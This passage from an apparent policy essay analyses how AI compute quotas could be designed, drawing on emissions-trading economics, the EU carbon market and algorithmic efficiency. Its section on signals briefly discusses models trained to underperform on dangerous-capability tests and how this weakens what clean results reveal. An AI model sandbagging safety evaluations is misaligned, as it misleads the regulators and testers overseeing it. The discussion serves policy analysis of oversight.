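In the two-year case, banking also beats a fixed price, such as a tax, when *c* < *b*(1 + φ). If φ is 0.5 and *b* is 1, banking is the best of the three for any *c* between 0.5 and 1.5. If φ is zero or negative, no value of *c* satisfies both conditions, so banking is never best.

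Flow pollutants have a φ of zero, while cuts in a long-lived stock pollutant in different years are close substitutes. Williams therefore thought that policy in 2002 was backwards, because the American sulphur dioxide and leaded petrol programmes allowed banking while the Kyoto agreement on greenhouse gases did not yet. The results assume that cost shocks are small and unrelated across years, that cutting in one year doesn't change the cost of cutting in another, and that costs and benefits have the same slopes every year. They also assume the regulator sets each policy as well as it can in advance.

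*Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (Weitzman, 2018) studies the case where φ is zero, but allows any relationship between the shocks in the two periods. The model has no discounting, and the basic cost and benefit curves are the same in both periods. Firms know both periods' costs from the start, while the regulator has to set its policy before learning either. Banking always ranks between a fixed price and fixed yearly quantities, even though the firms' better information ought to favour it. A fixed price is best if *c* is larger than *b*, and fixed yearly quantities are best if *b* is larger.

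Weitzman's formulas also show how much banking helps when *c* is larger. If shocks in the two periods have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, banking achieves (1 − ρ)/2 of the improvement that a fixed price would bring over yearly quantities. That is half if the shocks are uncorrelated and 5% if their correlation is 0.9. A boom in demand for AI that lasted for years would raise the value of quota in every year, so saving quota would help little.

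This ranking has exceptions. If harm depends only on total emissions, banking always beats fixed yearly limits. If politicians rule out a tax, banking may be the best remaining option, and Weitzman also suggests it as a compromise when nobody knows whether *b* or *c* is larger. The ranking also assumes that policy doesn't change within the two periods. Pizer and Prest find a larger role for banking when the regulator updates its policy, in *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*.

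For compute, φ depends on the kind of harm. If only total compute matters, restraint in one year is a perfect substitute for restraint in another, which favours banking. If the largest run matters most, restraint in one year complements restraint in another. Suppose developers plan one run of 4 units this year and another of 4 units next year. Cutting one to 3 leaves the largest run at 4, while cutting both brings it to 3. Williams's formulas assume that harm changes smoothly, so they don't apply exactly, but they suggest free banking is a poor choice in this case.

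### Saving when compute use is growing

Kling and Rubin worry that firms will emit too much early because costs and damages don't change over time. Fast growth in demand for compute would probably lead developers to save quota instead. *The Economics of Pollution Permit Banking in the Context of Title IV* (Schennach, 1998) shows that firms save permits whenever marginal cost would otherwise rise faster than the interest rate. In the American acid rain programme, firms had reason to save before 2000 because they knew the cap would tighten that year. Growing demand under a flat compute quota would give developers a similar reason to save.

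In the earlier example, business-as-usual compute is 100, 250 and 625 units over three years. Suppose the regulator issues 60 units of quota a year, the interest rate is 5%, and the value of one more unit is $100 times the fraction by which developers have cut their use. Developers take the price as given and can divide their compute finely.

| Rule | Use in years 1, 2 and 3 | Price in years 1, 2 and 3 |
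|---|---|---|
| No saving | 60, 60, 60 | $40, $76, $90 |
| Free saving | 24, 52, 104 | $76, $79, $83 |
| Saved quota loses 20% a year | 46, 72, 60 | $54, $71, $90 |
| Saved quota loses 50% a year | 60, 60, 60 | $40, $76, $90 |

Free saving raises compute use in the third year by 73%, so developers use the most compute when their models are most advanced. If a given amount of compute becomes more dangerous over time, the regulator should discourage this by shrinking saved quota instead of adding interest to it. With an interest rate of 5%, the formula for *E* gives a 20% discount if the harm from one more unit of compute grows by about 31% a year. Nobody knows the growth rate, and it may be negative if defences improve faster than models.

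A one-year expiry date wouldn't change the free-saving path. Developers would use their oldest quota first. In the second year they would use the 36 units saved from the first year plus 16 new ones, and save the other 44 new units for the third. An expiry date affects the market only when developers want to save more than it allows.

### Four years' quota in one run

Saving is riskier when a developer wants to train a single large model. Suppose a developer receives quota for 10²⁶ FLOP a year. If it saves three years' quota and adds the fourth, it can do one training run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its total compute over the four years is the same as if it had used its quota each year, but its largest run is four times the size.

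A discount reduces the size of this run. If saved quota loses a fraction *d* each year, a developer with an annual quota of *q* can build up a run of

*q*[1 + (1 − *d*) + (1 − *d*)² + (1 − *d*)³]

by the fourth year. However long it waits, the run can never exceed *q*/*d*. The table gives run sizes in units of 10²⁶ FLOP for a developer who buys no quota from others.

| Rule | Largest run in year 4 | Largest run after any wait |
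|---|---|---|
| No saving | 1 | 1 |
| Free saving | 4 | No limit |
| Saved quota loses 20% a year | 2.95 | 5 |
| Saved quota loses 50% a year | 1.88 | 2 |
| Quota expires one year after its year of issue | 2 | 2 |
| Free saving, with a limit of 2 per run | 2 | 2 |

Emissions trading has precedents for both restrictions. An American nitrogen oxides programme required firms to surrender extra permits when they used banked ones above a threshold, according to a table reproduced in Hasegawa and Salant. The EU did not let firms carry permits from the first phase of its carbon market into the second.

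However, trading between developers undermines both discounting and expiry. Suppose four developers each receive one unit of quota a year. The first sells its unit to the second in year one, to the third in year two and to the fourth in year three. In year four, it buys one unit from each of them and adds its own to do a four-unit run. No developer has saved any quota, so there is nothing to discount or expire. A regulator could ban explicit loans of quota, but developers could arrange these trades as ordinary sales and purchases.

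Only the limit per run reliably controls the size of the largest model. But it doesn't stop a developer with 4 units of saved quota from making two runs of 2 in the same year, and other developers could do the same. Expiry and discounts limit such surges across the whole market. With a one-year expiry, developers together can use at most two years' quota in one year, and with a 20% discount, at most five years' worth. A regulator worried about both large models and surges therefore needs a run limit as well as a discount or expiry date.

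A rule that let developers carry over Christoph's permits would need a run limit too. Saving is less of a concern under Bornstein and Bedi's inference quota, because a developer can use saved quota to answer more requests later but not to train a larger model.

### The case for some saving

A complete ban on saving would make the price less stable. In the growth example, the price more than doubles without saving but rises by only 10% with free saving. Fell, Mackenzie and Pizer's *Prices versus Quantities versus Bankable Quantities* models firms that are uncertain about the future and can borrow only a limited amount, which is more realistic than Weitzman's perfect foresight. It identifies conditions under which banking reduces price volatility and lowers expected costs. In simulations that Hasegawa and Salant describe, banking is nearly as good as a tax for the first 10 to 20 years, when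 firms are less likely to run out of saved permits.

A ban on saving quota would also encourage waste at the end of each year. If unused quota became worthless on 31 December, a developer with 10²⁵ FLOP left would use it for any training worth more than the chip time and electricity. It might even start a large run before finishing its safety tests. Letting quota expire a year later would weaken this pressure, since developers could use their old quota first and save the new.

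The strongest reason to allow saving is that it lets developers delay training runs. Without it, a developer that postpones a run of 10²⁶ FLOP until January loses its entire quota for that run. If saved quota is discounted by 20%, the developer must buy the missing fifth or train a slightly smaller model. A regulator who thinks a year's delay is valuable might apply no discount for the first year and a large one after that. Developers could still accumulate two years' quota, which is acceptable if the run limit is low enough.

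The case for borrowing is much weaker. In the growth example developers want to save, so a ban on borrowing wouldn't constrain them. A developer that borrowed could train a dangerous model now and then fail to return the quota, and taking away its later allowances wouldn't undo the training. Hasegawa and Salant point out that even programmes that ban borrowing usually allow it in practice within each compliance period, because firms can emit first and hand over permits at the end. To prevent this, a compute regulator would have to collect the full quota for a run before the run begins.

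## Should the quota be fixed in advance or respond to events?

A compute quota should mostly follow a schedule that the regulator fixes in advance. The regulator should tighten it quickly if there is evidence of danger, but shouldn't loosen it automatically when demand surges. Under the constant-price policy for carbon, the regulator issues a new allowance for every unexpected tonne. Doing the same for compute is risky, because whatever makes developers suddenly want more compute may also make it more dangerous.

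### Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantities

A regulator may have to commit to a price or a quantity before it knows what cuts will cost firms. Under a fixed quantity, firms make the same total cut whatever it costs, while under a fixed price they cut less if cutting turns out to be expensive and more if it is cheap. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), worked out which policy does better on average.

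Let *q* be the size of the cut, *B*(*q*) the harm it prevents and *C*(*q*) its cost. The regulator aims for the cut at which it expects the last unit to prevent exactly as much harm as it costs. The marginal cost then turns out to be higher by α. Under a fixed price, firms shrink their cut by α/*C*″, where *C*″ is the slope of marginal cost. Compared with a fixed quantity, society gains α²/(2*C*″) because firms skip the most expensive cuts. It also loses something, because the cuts that firms skip would have prevented more harm than the last planned unit did. That adds *B*″α²/(2*C*″²), which is negative because *B*″, the slope of marginal benefit, is negative. If σ² is the variance of α, the average advantage of a price over a quantity is

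Δ = σ²(*B*″ + *C*″)/(2*C*″²).

A price is better when marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit, and a quantity is better when it is flatter.

In a new example, the regulator plans to cut compute use by 50 units. It expects the last unit cut to cost developers $100 and to prevent $100 of harm. Each further unit costs $2 more to cut than the one before (*C*″ = 2). The regulator's estimate of marginal cost is typically wrong by $10, so σ² is 100. If marginal cost turns out to be $10 higher than estimated, developers facing a fixed price cut 5 fewer units than planned and save $525.

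- If *B*″ is −0.5, the missing cuts cause $506.25 of harm. The price is better, with Δ = $18.75.
- If *B*″ is −6, they cause $575 of harm. The quantity is better, with Δ = −$50.

Weitzman illustrates a steep marginal benefit with a river that becomes unfit for swimming beyond a certain level of pollution. A dangerous capability that appears once training runs reach a certain size would be similar.

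Setting a price can also lead to large mistakes when marginal cost is nearly flat. If *C*″ were 0.2 instead of 2, with *B*″ at −0.5, a $10 error would change the cut by 50 units, the entire planned cut, and Δ would be −$375. Nobody knows the slopes for compute, and Weitzman concludes that planners unsure of the slopes will often prefer quantities because they avoid very bad mistakes.

Weitzman finds that when there are many independent producers, prices have an extra advantage over a separate fixed quota for each one, because prices lead producers with low costs to produce more. Trade gives quotas the same advantage, so it isn't a reason to prefer a price to tradable quotas.

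### When a surge in demand is a warning

Uncertainty about harm doesn't appear in the formula because Weitzman assumes it is unrelated to uncertainty about cost. In a footnote, he corrects for cases where they are related by subtracting their covariance divided by *C*″. *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice* (Stavins 1996) focuses on this correction. It favours a quantity if restraint tends to be most expensive when it prevents the most harm, because a fixed price would let firms restrain themselves less at those times. If harm tends to be low when costs are high, the correction favours a price.

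Pizer and Prest, writing about pollution, say that such a correlation could in theory overturn Weitzman's ranking, but that nobody has shown it to matter in practice. Compute could well be different, because the cost of restricting it is the value developers would have got from it, which depends on what the compute can do.

Let *k* be the amount by which the harm from one more unit of compute rises for each $1 rise in that unit's value to developers. The table continues the example with *B*″ = −0.5, in which a price was better. In the table, an extra unit of compute has just become worth $10 more to developers. Under a fixed price, the regulator would issue 5 more units regardless of *k*. The losses are relative to the best response.

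| *k* | Best change in quota | Best price | Loss with fixed quota | Loss with fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4 | $102 | $20.00 | $1.25 |
| 0.5 | +2 | $106 | $5.00 | $11.25 |
| 1 | 0 | $110 | $0 | $31.25 |
| 1.5 | −2 | $114 | $5.00 | $61.25 |

The fixed quota is the better of the two when *k* is above 0.375. If *k* is above 1, the regulator should respond to the surge by withdrawing quota rather than issuing more.

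The value of *k* depends on why demand rose. If electricity became cheaper, developers would want more compute but each unit would be no more dangerous, so *k* would be about zero. If developers found that a slightly larger model could do much of their research for them, compute would become more valuable to them and riskier for everyone else, and *k* could easily exceed 1. Better safeguards might make *k* negative, since customers would buy more and each unit would do less harm. In all of these cases the regulator would see a higher price for quota but couldn't tell the cause from the price alone.

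The choice also depends on how long a surge lasts. *The Role of Stocks & Shocks Concepts in the Debate Over Price vs. Quantity* (Parsons and Taschini, 2011) concludes that temporary cost shocks favour a price and permanent ones favour a quantity. Newell and Pizer's *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* similarly finds that harms from a long-lived stock tend to favour a price, but less so when cost shocks persist. Many shocks to compute demand are probably persistent, since a new training method doesn't go away after a year.

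### Responding to saved quota

Between a fixed quantity and a fixed price lies the rule in Kollenberg and Taschini's *Emissions trading systems with cap adjustments* (2016), which ties the supply of permits to how many firms have saved. Firms decide how much to abate by looking at their required abatement:

expected future emissions without abatement − expected future permits − saved permits.

Suppose developers expect to want 1,000 units of compute and receive 700 units of quota, and they have 100 saved. The required restraint is then 200 units. A recession lowers the compute they want by 80. With a fixed quota, the required restraint falls to 120 and the price drops. If the regulator withdraws 40 units of quota, the required restraint is 160 and the price drops less. If it withdraws 80, the required restraint stays at 200 and the price doesn't change.

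A large stock of saved permits often means weak demand in carbon markets, but in a compute market it may mean that developers are saving for rapid growth. Cutting the supply in response could still be sensible, because the saved quota could fuel a surge later. But it would also penalise developers for postponing training. If quota expires after a year, the stock will be small and contain little information.

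### Responding to the price

In *Smart Cap*, Karp and Traeger (2025) propose a cap that depends on the market price. The regulator issues a fixed number of certificates and announces in advance how much each will cover at every price. It chooses this schedule so that the cost of using one more unit always equals the harm from that unit.

In a new example, there are 100 certificates, and the last unit of compute does $50 of harm plus $0.50 for every unit in total use. The regulator announces that each certificate will cover 0.9 units at a certificate price of $85.50, 1 unit at $100 and 1.1 units at $115.50. If demand pushes the price up to $115.50, total use rises to 110 units and each unit costs a developer $115.50/1.1 = $105. This equals the harm done by the last unit, which is $50 + 0.50 × 110 = $105. The regulator doesn't have to know any developer's costs, because it can infer what it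 needs from the market price.

This rule expands the cap when demand rises because the example assumes that the surge doesn't change the harm from a given amount of use. Karp and Traeger prove that when a shock does change the harm, the best response depends on how much it raises marginal harm relative to marginal value. If it raises harm by less (*k* below 1 in the table), the cap should expand, though by less than in the example. If it raises both equally (*k* equal to 1), an ordinary fixed cap is best. If it raises harm by more (*k* above 1), the cap should shrink as the price rises.

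The last case is realistic even for carbon. When green technology progresses more slowly than expected, abatement costs more today, but future emissions will also be higher, so a tonne emitted today does more harm. Karp and Traeger roughly estimate that an innovation has a quarter of its long-run effect within five years, as firms adopt it. At that speed, if 3°C of warming would reduce world output by 5%, the global carbon cap should shrink as the price rises. Under their baseline assumption of milder damages, the cap should still expand slightly as the price rises.

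In Karp and Traeger's model, the market settles even though a shrinking cap raises the price, which shrinks the cap further. It settles because demand falls fast enough as each certificate covers less. A few large buyers are a bigger problem, because if a lower price brings more quota, a developer large enough to move the price can get more by bidding less. The paper finds that a single dominant buyer would then emit more than the optimal amount. If the cap instead expanded as the price rose, the buyer would emit too little, which wastes some value but isn't dangerous. Karp and Traeger analyse only one dominant buyer, so it is unclear how five large developers would behave.

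California's cap-and-trade program partly uses a simpler rule, with a price floor and a price ceiling. With a ceiling on the price of compute quota, the regulator would have to sell developers as much extra quota as they wanted at that price, which could be a great deal just after a breakthrough. With a floor, the regulator would refuse to sell quota below a minimum price, so the floor could only shrink the total quota.

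The regulator could also tie the cap to something it can observe directly. Karp and Traeger recommend using national income to deal with recessions. But Newell and Pizer, in *Indexed regulation*, compare fixed carbon caps with caps indexed to national income and find that neither is clearly better across countries. For compute, an index of electricity or chip prices could help the regulator recognise harmless surges. An index of AI companies' revenue would be worse, because revenue also rises when models become more capable.

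### Updating the quota as evidence arrives

Regulators can also revise a quota when they get new information. This works better than one might expect if firms anticipate the revision. Pizer and Prest's basic model has two periods with the same costs and benefits. The regulator sets the first quota before it knows those costs and benefits and the second afterwards, and firms can move permits freely between the periods.

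Suppose the regulator issues 100 units of compute quota for the first year, and new evidence then shows that 80 a year would be best. It issues 60 for the second year, which brings the total to 160. Developers hear the same evidence and expect the cut, so they save 20 units in the first year and use 80 in both. The first year's use is right even though the first year's quota was wrong. In general, if *q*\* is the best yearly amount and *q*₁ the first quota, the second quota should be

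*q*₂ = *q*\* + (*q*\* − *q*₁).

A regulator who fixed a price couldn't do this, because the expectation of a higher tax next year doesn't change this year's tax.

A ban on saving quota would prevent this, because developers would use all 100 units in the first year. Allowing them to carry quota over for one year would be enough in this example. A ban on borrowing would only stop developers who expect more quota next year from using some of it now. If the regulator allows some saving but no borrowing, bad news about safety can reduce compute use early, while good news can't increase it until the regulator issues more quota. This asymmetry is sensible when mistakes are hard to undo. But a heavy discount on saved quota would weaken the early reduction, because developers would lose part of whatever they saved.

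The same mechanism also passes on bad policy. If developers expect lobbying to produce a generous quota next year, they have no reason to save, and if they can borrow they will use more at once. Pizer and Prest call such influences political noise. In their model a price becomes better when

variance of noise > σ²_η + (*b*/*c*)²σ²_θ.

Here σ_η and σ_θ are the typical sizes of genuine news about harm and about cost, *b* is how steeply marginal benefit falls and *c* is how steeply marginal cost rises. With *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 2, and with news that typically moves marginal harm by $6 and marginal cost by $10, the right-hand side is 36 + 6.25 = 42.25. A price is therefore better if politics typically distorts the regulator's view of harm by more than $6.50. In the published version of their paper, Pizer and Prest add that the case for prices is stronger if firms predict policy badly.

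In the American sulphur dioxide market, firms began to expect in 2004 that a stricter rule, based on new evidence about health, would apply from 2010. The permit price rose at once. From 2006, it fell almost to zero as the Environmental Protection Agency reconsidered the rule and a court later struck it down. Pizer and Prest count the rise as information and the fall as equally large noise, so they leave open whether a tax would have done better.

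Political noise could be worse for compute quotas than for emissions caps, because the evidence is newer and harder to interpret and a handful of companies stand to gain a lot from a looser quota. The quarterly reviews in California's SB 27 would let officials react quickly to danger, but they would also give lobbyists four chances a year to influence the quota.

### Europe's Market Stability Reserve

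The EU has more experience than anyone else with a cap that responds to events. The recession after 2008 and policies promoting renewable energy left firms with surplus allowances, and the price collapsed. The EU first postponed some auctions, then created the Market Stability Reserve, which began operating in 2019.

Each year the European Commission counts the allowances in circulation. If there are fewer than 400 million, it releases 100 million from the reserve. If there are more than 833 million, it auctions fewer and puts the difference in the reserve. At first it withheld 24% of the total above that threshold, so it withheld 200 million allowances if the count was 834 million and none if it was 832 million. A firm or a group of traders could have gained a lot from a small change in holdings near the threshold. In 2023 the EU smoothed this step, and when the count is between 833 and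 1,096 million, the Commission now withholds only the excess over 833 million.

Under its original design, the reserve only moved allowances to later years, which matters only if firms want to borrow and can't. Since 2023, the EU has also cancelled any allowances in the reserve above a limit, most recently 400 million. (This is separate from the 400 million in circulation that triggers a release.) It has cancelled more than 3 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026). That is roughly three years of the market's emissions, so the total supply now responds to events.

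The EU approved the cancellations in early 2018, and the allowance price roughly tripled that year, before the reserve had taken in any allowances. This fits the theory that the price depends on the total supply of allowances that firms expect, but the reserve probably wasn't the only cause. Benmir, Roman and Taschini (2025), in *Weitzman meets Taylor*, find that changes in the cost of abatement were the main driver of the price in this period. Energy prices, climate policies outside the market and the supply of allowances also mattered.

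### How a responsive cap can backfire

A reserve that responds to the number of allowances in circulation can raise total emissions when firms anticipate a future policy (Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl, 2021, *An Endogenous Emissions Cap Produces a Green Paradox*). If a government announces that it will close coal plants in ten years, firms expect to need fewer allowances then, so they save fewer today and emit more. With fewer allowances in circulation, the reserve takes in less, the EU cancels less, and the total that firms may emit rises.

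A small new example shows the same thing for compute. The regulator issues 100 units of quota in each of two years and cancels 24% of any quota developers save. Developers' marginal costs rise equally steeply in both years, and they trade across the years until the price is the same in both.

| Policy | Saved in year 1 | Cancelled | Total use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other policy | 40 | 9.6 | 190.4 |
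| New law cuts demand by 22 in year 2 | 27.5 | 6.6 | 193.4 |
| New law cuts demand by 22 in year 1 | 52.5 | 12.6 | 187.4 |

If the regulator adjusts the quota in response to how much quota is saved, a liability law that takes effect next year would increase total compute use by 3 units, whereas the same law would reduce it by 3 units if it took effect immediately. With a fixed quota of 200 units, neither start date would change the total. A regulator that uses saved quota as a signal therefore has to watch every other AI law with a delayed start.

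### The 2026 reform

In April 2026 the European Commission proposed to stop cancelling allowances, which would let the reserve keep them as a buffer (*EU reinforces the stability and predictability of its carbon market*, 2026). Some traders had expected a more drastic proposal because politicians had called for the EU to weaken the market severely or even suspend it, according to Energy Connects' *EU Offers Carbon Market Concessions to Tame Energy Prices*. On 20 October, EU governments and the European Parliament agreed to keep the cancellations but raise the threshold for them from 400 million to 700 million allowances. Parliament approved the deal on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, according to Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*.

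In July the Commission also proposed loosening the cap after 2030. The cap would fall by 3.7% a year from 2031 and by 1.7% a year from 2036, compared with 4.4% a year from 2028 under the current rules. ICAP notes that the EU would then issue allowances into the 2040s instead of stopping around 2039. According to the Commission, the reserve would absorb allowances at a rate of 12%.

These changes could be a response to new information or just noise. The slower decline is consistent with the EU's target of a 90% net cut in emissions by 2040, and a market with fewer allowances plausibly needs different thresholds. But Öko-Institut's *Out of balance* warns that a higher cap could weaken the price signal and lock in carbon-intensive technology. Either way, within seven months the cancellation limit went from 400 million allowances, to a proposal to abolish it, to 700 million. Firms can't treat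 a formula as a commitment if politicians rewrite it whenever prices get too high.

### What stable prices are worth

Benmir and colleagues estimate how much better a well-designed rule could do. They build a model of the European economy from 2013 to 2019 and compare the actual cap with an ideal price equal to the harm from each tonne. They report that the actual carbon price varied about 80 times as much as the ideal one. They then test a "Carbon Cap Rule" of the form

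*Q* = *Q̄* + φₑ × (gap in emissions) + φ_z × (gap in abatement costs),

where *Q̄* is the normal cap and each gap is a percentage deviation from the normal level. The values that minimise price volatility are φ_z = 0.185 and φₑ = −0.003. The regulator thus issues more allowances when abatement becomes expensive and very slightly fewer when emissions are too high.

| | Actual EU cap | Ideal price | Carbon Cap Rule |
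|---|---|---|---|
| Variability of carbon price | 19.17% | 0.31% | 3.51% |
| Variability of abatement cost | 18.33% | 9.33% | 8.29% |
| Variability of emissions | 0.90% | 2.44% | 2.46% |
| Yearly welfare loss, share of consumption | 0.006% | – | 0.0036% |

Benmir and colleagues report that the rule cuts volatility by 55% and welfare losses by 40%, but their headline figures don't quite match their own results. In those results, the variability of the price falls by 82%, and the 55% figure is for abatement costs. The actual price varies 62 times as much as the ideal one, rather than the 80 times given in the headline figures. With either set of numbers, the rule makes prices much steadier.

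The gain is small, however. For an economy that consumes €1 trillion a year, the welfare loss falls from €60 million to €36 million. Benmir and colleagues point out that the carbon price averaged only about €7.50 in those years and that the loss would be larger at a higher price. They also argue that volatile prices discourage investment in cleaner technology.

The rule steadies prices by letting emissions vary nearly three times as much. That is reasonable for carbon, because one unusually high year does little extra damage. For compute, it would shift risk from developers to the public, since developers would have steadier costs but everyone else would face larger surges in training. The regulator would also need to know the current cost of using less compute, but Benmir and colleagues could only infer abatement costs afterwards, from prices and emissions.

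### Choosing a signal for a compute quota

A compute regulator could adjust the quota in response to the quota price, the amount of saved quota, safety test results or reported incidents, but developers and politicians could distort all four.

| Signal | What a rise may mean | How developers could game it | How politics could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota price | Compute is more valuable, and perhaps more dangerous | Bid low, hoard quota or trade with partners at false prices | Pressure to issue more whenever the price hurts industry |
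| Saved quota | Demand is weak, or developers expect growth | Use up quota on low-value training, or move it to partners | Fights over thresholds, as in Europe |
| Dangerous capabilities in tests | Models can do more harm | Train models to underperform, or submit a weaker version | Pressure on the testers, or on the choice of tests |
| Incidents | Harm is already happening | Fail to report, or blame users | One vivid case matters more than many serious ones |

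The price and the stock of saved quota are easy to measure but hard to interpret. Tests and incidents are closer to the harm the regulator cares about, but they are easier to hide. A regulator should therefore use market signals mainly as a reason to investigate. If the price jumps, the regulator could ask developers what they plan to train before deciding whether to change anything. A minimum auction price is the only market rule it could safely automate.

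Tests are more useful for tightening the quota than for loosening it, because developers could train their models to do badly on them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that leading models have gained a dangerous capability. Without such training, a test detects the capability 90% of the time when it is present and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when it is absent. An alarm then raises the chance to 67%, and a clean result lowers it to 1%. If developers train their models to do badly, so that the test detects the capability only 40% of the time, an alarm still raises the chance to 47%, which is a good reason to act. But a clean result lowers it only to 7%, which provides little reassurance.

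Incidents arrive too irregularly for a simple count to be a good trigger for changing the quota. If serious incidents occur at random and average two a year, about one year in seven will have four or more, even if the underlying risk stays the same. A rule that cut the quota whenever incidents doubled would often react to chance. The severity of an incident is a better trigger, particularly if an independent body investigates the incident before the quota is changed.

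The regulator could publish quotas for several years ahead but auction them in stages, and cancel the later stages if a test or an incident revealed a serious danger. Cancelling unsold quota is easier than taking back quota that developers already hold, and it wouldn't interrupt runs for which they hold all the quota they need. Since a clean test result may mean little, the regulator should be willing to accept the full schedule without any test results. The regulator should raise the quota above that schedule only at a planned review, with published reasons, so that an industry campaign during a price spike can't produce an immediate increase.

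Developers would then have a reason to conceal bad results, because a discovery could reduce their quota. A company with 28% of the quota would bear only about 28% of a cut, with its rivals bearing the rest, so it would be less tempted to conceal a result than if it bore the whole cut. But a company that found a dangerous capability could buy quota before reporting it and profit when the cut raised the price. The regulator would need to ban such trading, much as stock markets ban insider dealing, and have independent testers examine models before developers know the results.

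## How should quotas account for better algorithms?

The regulator should shrink a compute quota every year, because better algorithms let developers do more with each FLOP. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a fixed quota will, after three years, allow models that would take 27 times the quota to build today. Estimates of the actual rate differ several-fold, so the regulator should publish a schedule of cuts, revise it yearly as it measures efficiency, and cut faster if tests show that models are improving more than planned.

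### Effective compute and the size of the quota

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. In symbols,

*K* = *A* × *C*,

where *C* is physical compute in FLOP and *A* is algorithmic efficiency, which equals 1 in the starting year. If new methods let a developer match last year's model with a third of the FLOP, *A* has tripled. "Algorithmic" is a loose word here, because better training data raises *A* too.

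Suppose the regulator wants *K* to grow by a factor of *G* each year while *A* grows by a factor of *a*. If next year's quota is *C*′, next year's effective compute is *aA* × *C*′. The regulator wants this to equal *G* × *A* × *C*. Cancelling *A* gives

*C*′/*C* = *G*/*a*.

The quota can grow if *G* is larger than *a*, but must shrink if *a* is larger. With *a* = 3 and a target of *G* = 2:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
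|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Effective compute under a flat quota of 100 | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 |
| Quota that meets the target | 100 | 66.7 | 44.4 | 29.6 |
| Effective compute under that quota | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |

To stop effective compute from growing at all, the regulator would have to cut the quota by two-thirds every year.

A flat quota would still slow the growth of effective compute. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). If training compute grew at that rate and algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, effective compute would grow 7.8-fold a year without a quota and threefold with a flat one.

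A quota in GPU-hours needs a further correction for faster chips. If each GPU-hour delivers 1.3 times as many FLOP as the year before, the quota must change by a factor of *G*/(1.3*a*) each year. In the example, it would fall by 49% a year instead of 33%.

Limits on the size of a single run have to shrink at the same rate, and so do exemptions for small models. With *a* = 3, SB 27's exemption for models below 10²⁵ FLOP, if left unchanged, would in three years cover models that would take 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train with today's methods. Heim and Koessler agree that better algorithms are a reason to lower compute thresholds over time, but they also give reasons to raise them, such as models of a given size turning out to be less risky than people feared.

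Better algorithms also strengthen the case against letting developers save quota at full value. A FLOP saved for a year does three times as much effective work as one used now. If harm is proportional to effective compute and the interest rate is 5%, a unit of quota saved for a year should therefore be worth only 1.05/3 = 0.35 units, a discount of 65% compared with the 20% considered earlier.

### Why efficiency is different for carbon

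Better algorithms raise effective compute even when total compute stays at the cap. A developer that learns to train the same model with half the compute still has the model, along with any dangers it poses, and can use the spare quota to train another model or a bigger one. By contrast, when a factory installs a cleaner furnace, the emissions it avoids do no harm. The factory may sell its spare allowances to another firm, but total emissions stay at the cap and each tonne does as much damage as before.

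Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of greater efficiency. The "access effect" is that more people can afford to train a model of a given quality. The "performance effect" is that everyone, including the biggest spenders, can train a better model on the same budget. They expect the biggest spenders to discover most dangerous capabilities first, with others following as costs fall. Under a flat quota, then, the leaders would keep advancing and everyone else would keep catching up. Epoch AI found that even open models that run on a home graphics card already trail the leading models by a year or less.

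A quota also makes it more profitable to look for better algorithms. Suppose chips and electricity cost a developer $1 million per unit of compute, and the developer discovers how to do a 10-unit training run with 8 units. Without a quota, the discovery saves $2 million. If quota costs another $4 million per unit, it saves $10 million. This extra incentive to innovate is one of the main attractions of a carbon market because it makes the cap cheaper to meet, but in a compute market it partly undoes the cap.

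### Did export controls make DeepSeek more efficient?

Bornstein and Bedi cite the usual example of scarcity leading to better algorithms, the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Under American export controls, DeepSeek trained its V3 model on Nvidia's H800, a chip with slower connections to other chips, and its engineers wrote software to keep the chips busy while data moved between them. Within months, DeepSeek seemed to have caught up with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, using less training compute. If the controls caused this, a compute quota might make every developer similarly inventive.

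DeepSeek's progress looks typical, though. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and outperformed it on many tasks, using about a sixth of GPT-4's estimated training compute. That is an efficiency gain of roughly 2.8-fold a year, close to what many researchers think the whole industry was achieving. Software that hides slow connections between chips saves chip time but not FLOP, so it can't explain why V3 needed fewer FLOP.

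American developers made similar gains without the pressure of export controls. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on a standard test of general knowledge. Epoch AI infers from this an improvement of two- to fivefold a year. In 2022 the American company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the original price, according to Pilz and colleagues, although cheaper chips may explain some of the saving. DeepSeek may also have relied on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

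Export controls on chips probably affected which problems DeepSeek's engineers worked on, but there is little evidence that they sped up its progress overall. This is only mildly reassuring about quotas, because most of the world's leading developers could still buy more chips and so had less reason to economise. A quota would put all of them under pressure to economise at the same time.

### Algorithm research needs compute too

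A quota could also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with older and newer methods and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same performance. Most individual changes cut the compute needed by less than half. The exception was the switch from the LSTM, an older design, to the Transformer, which nearly all of today's language models use. The reduction from that switch grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a more demanding one.

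Gains of this kind depend on developers using more compute, and small experiments may not reveal them. Gundlach and colleagues therefore think that limits on compute, including legal ones, may slow algorithmic progress substantially. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, reports the same difficulty, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale" (quoted by Epoch AI).

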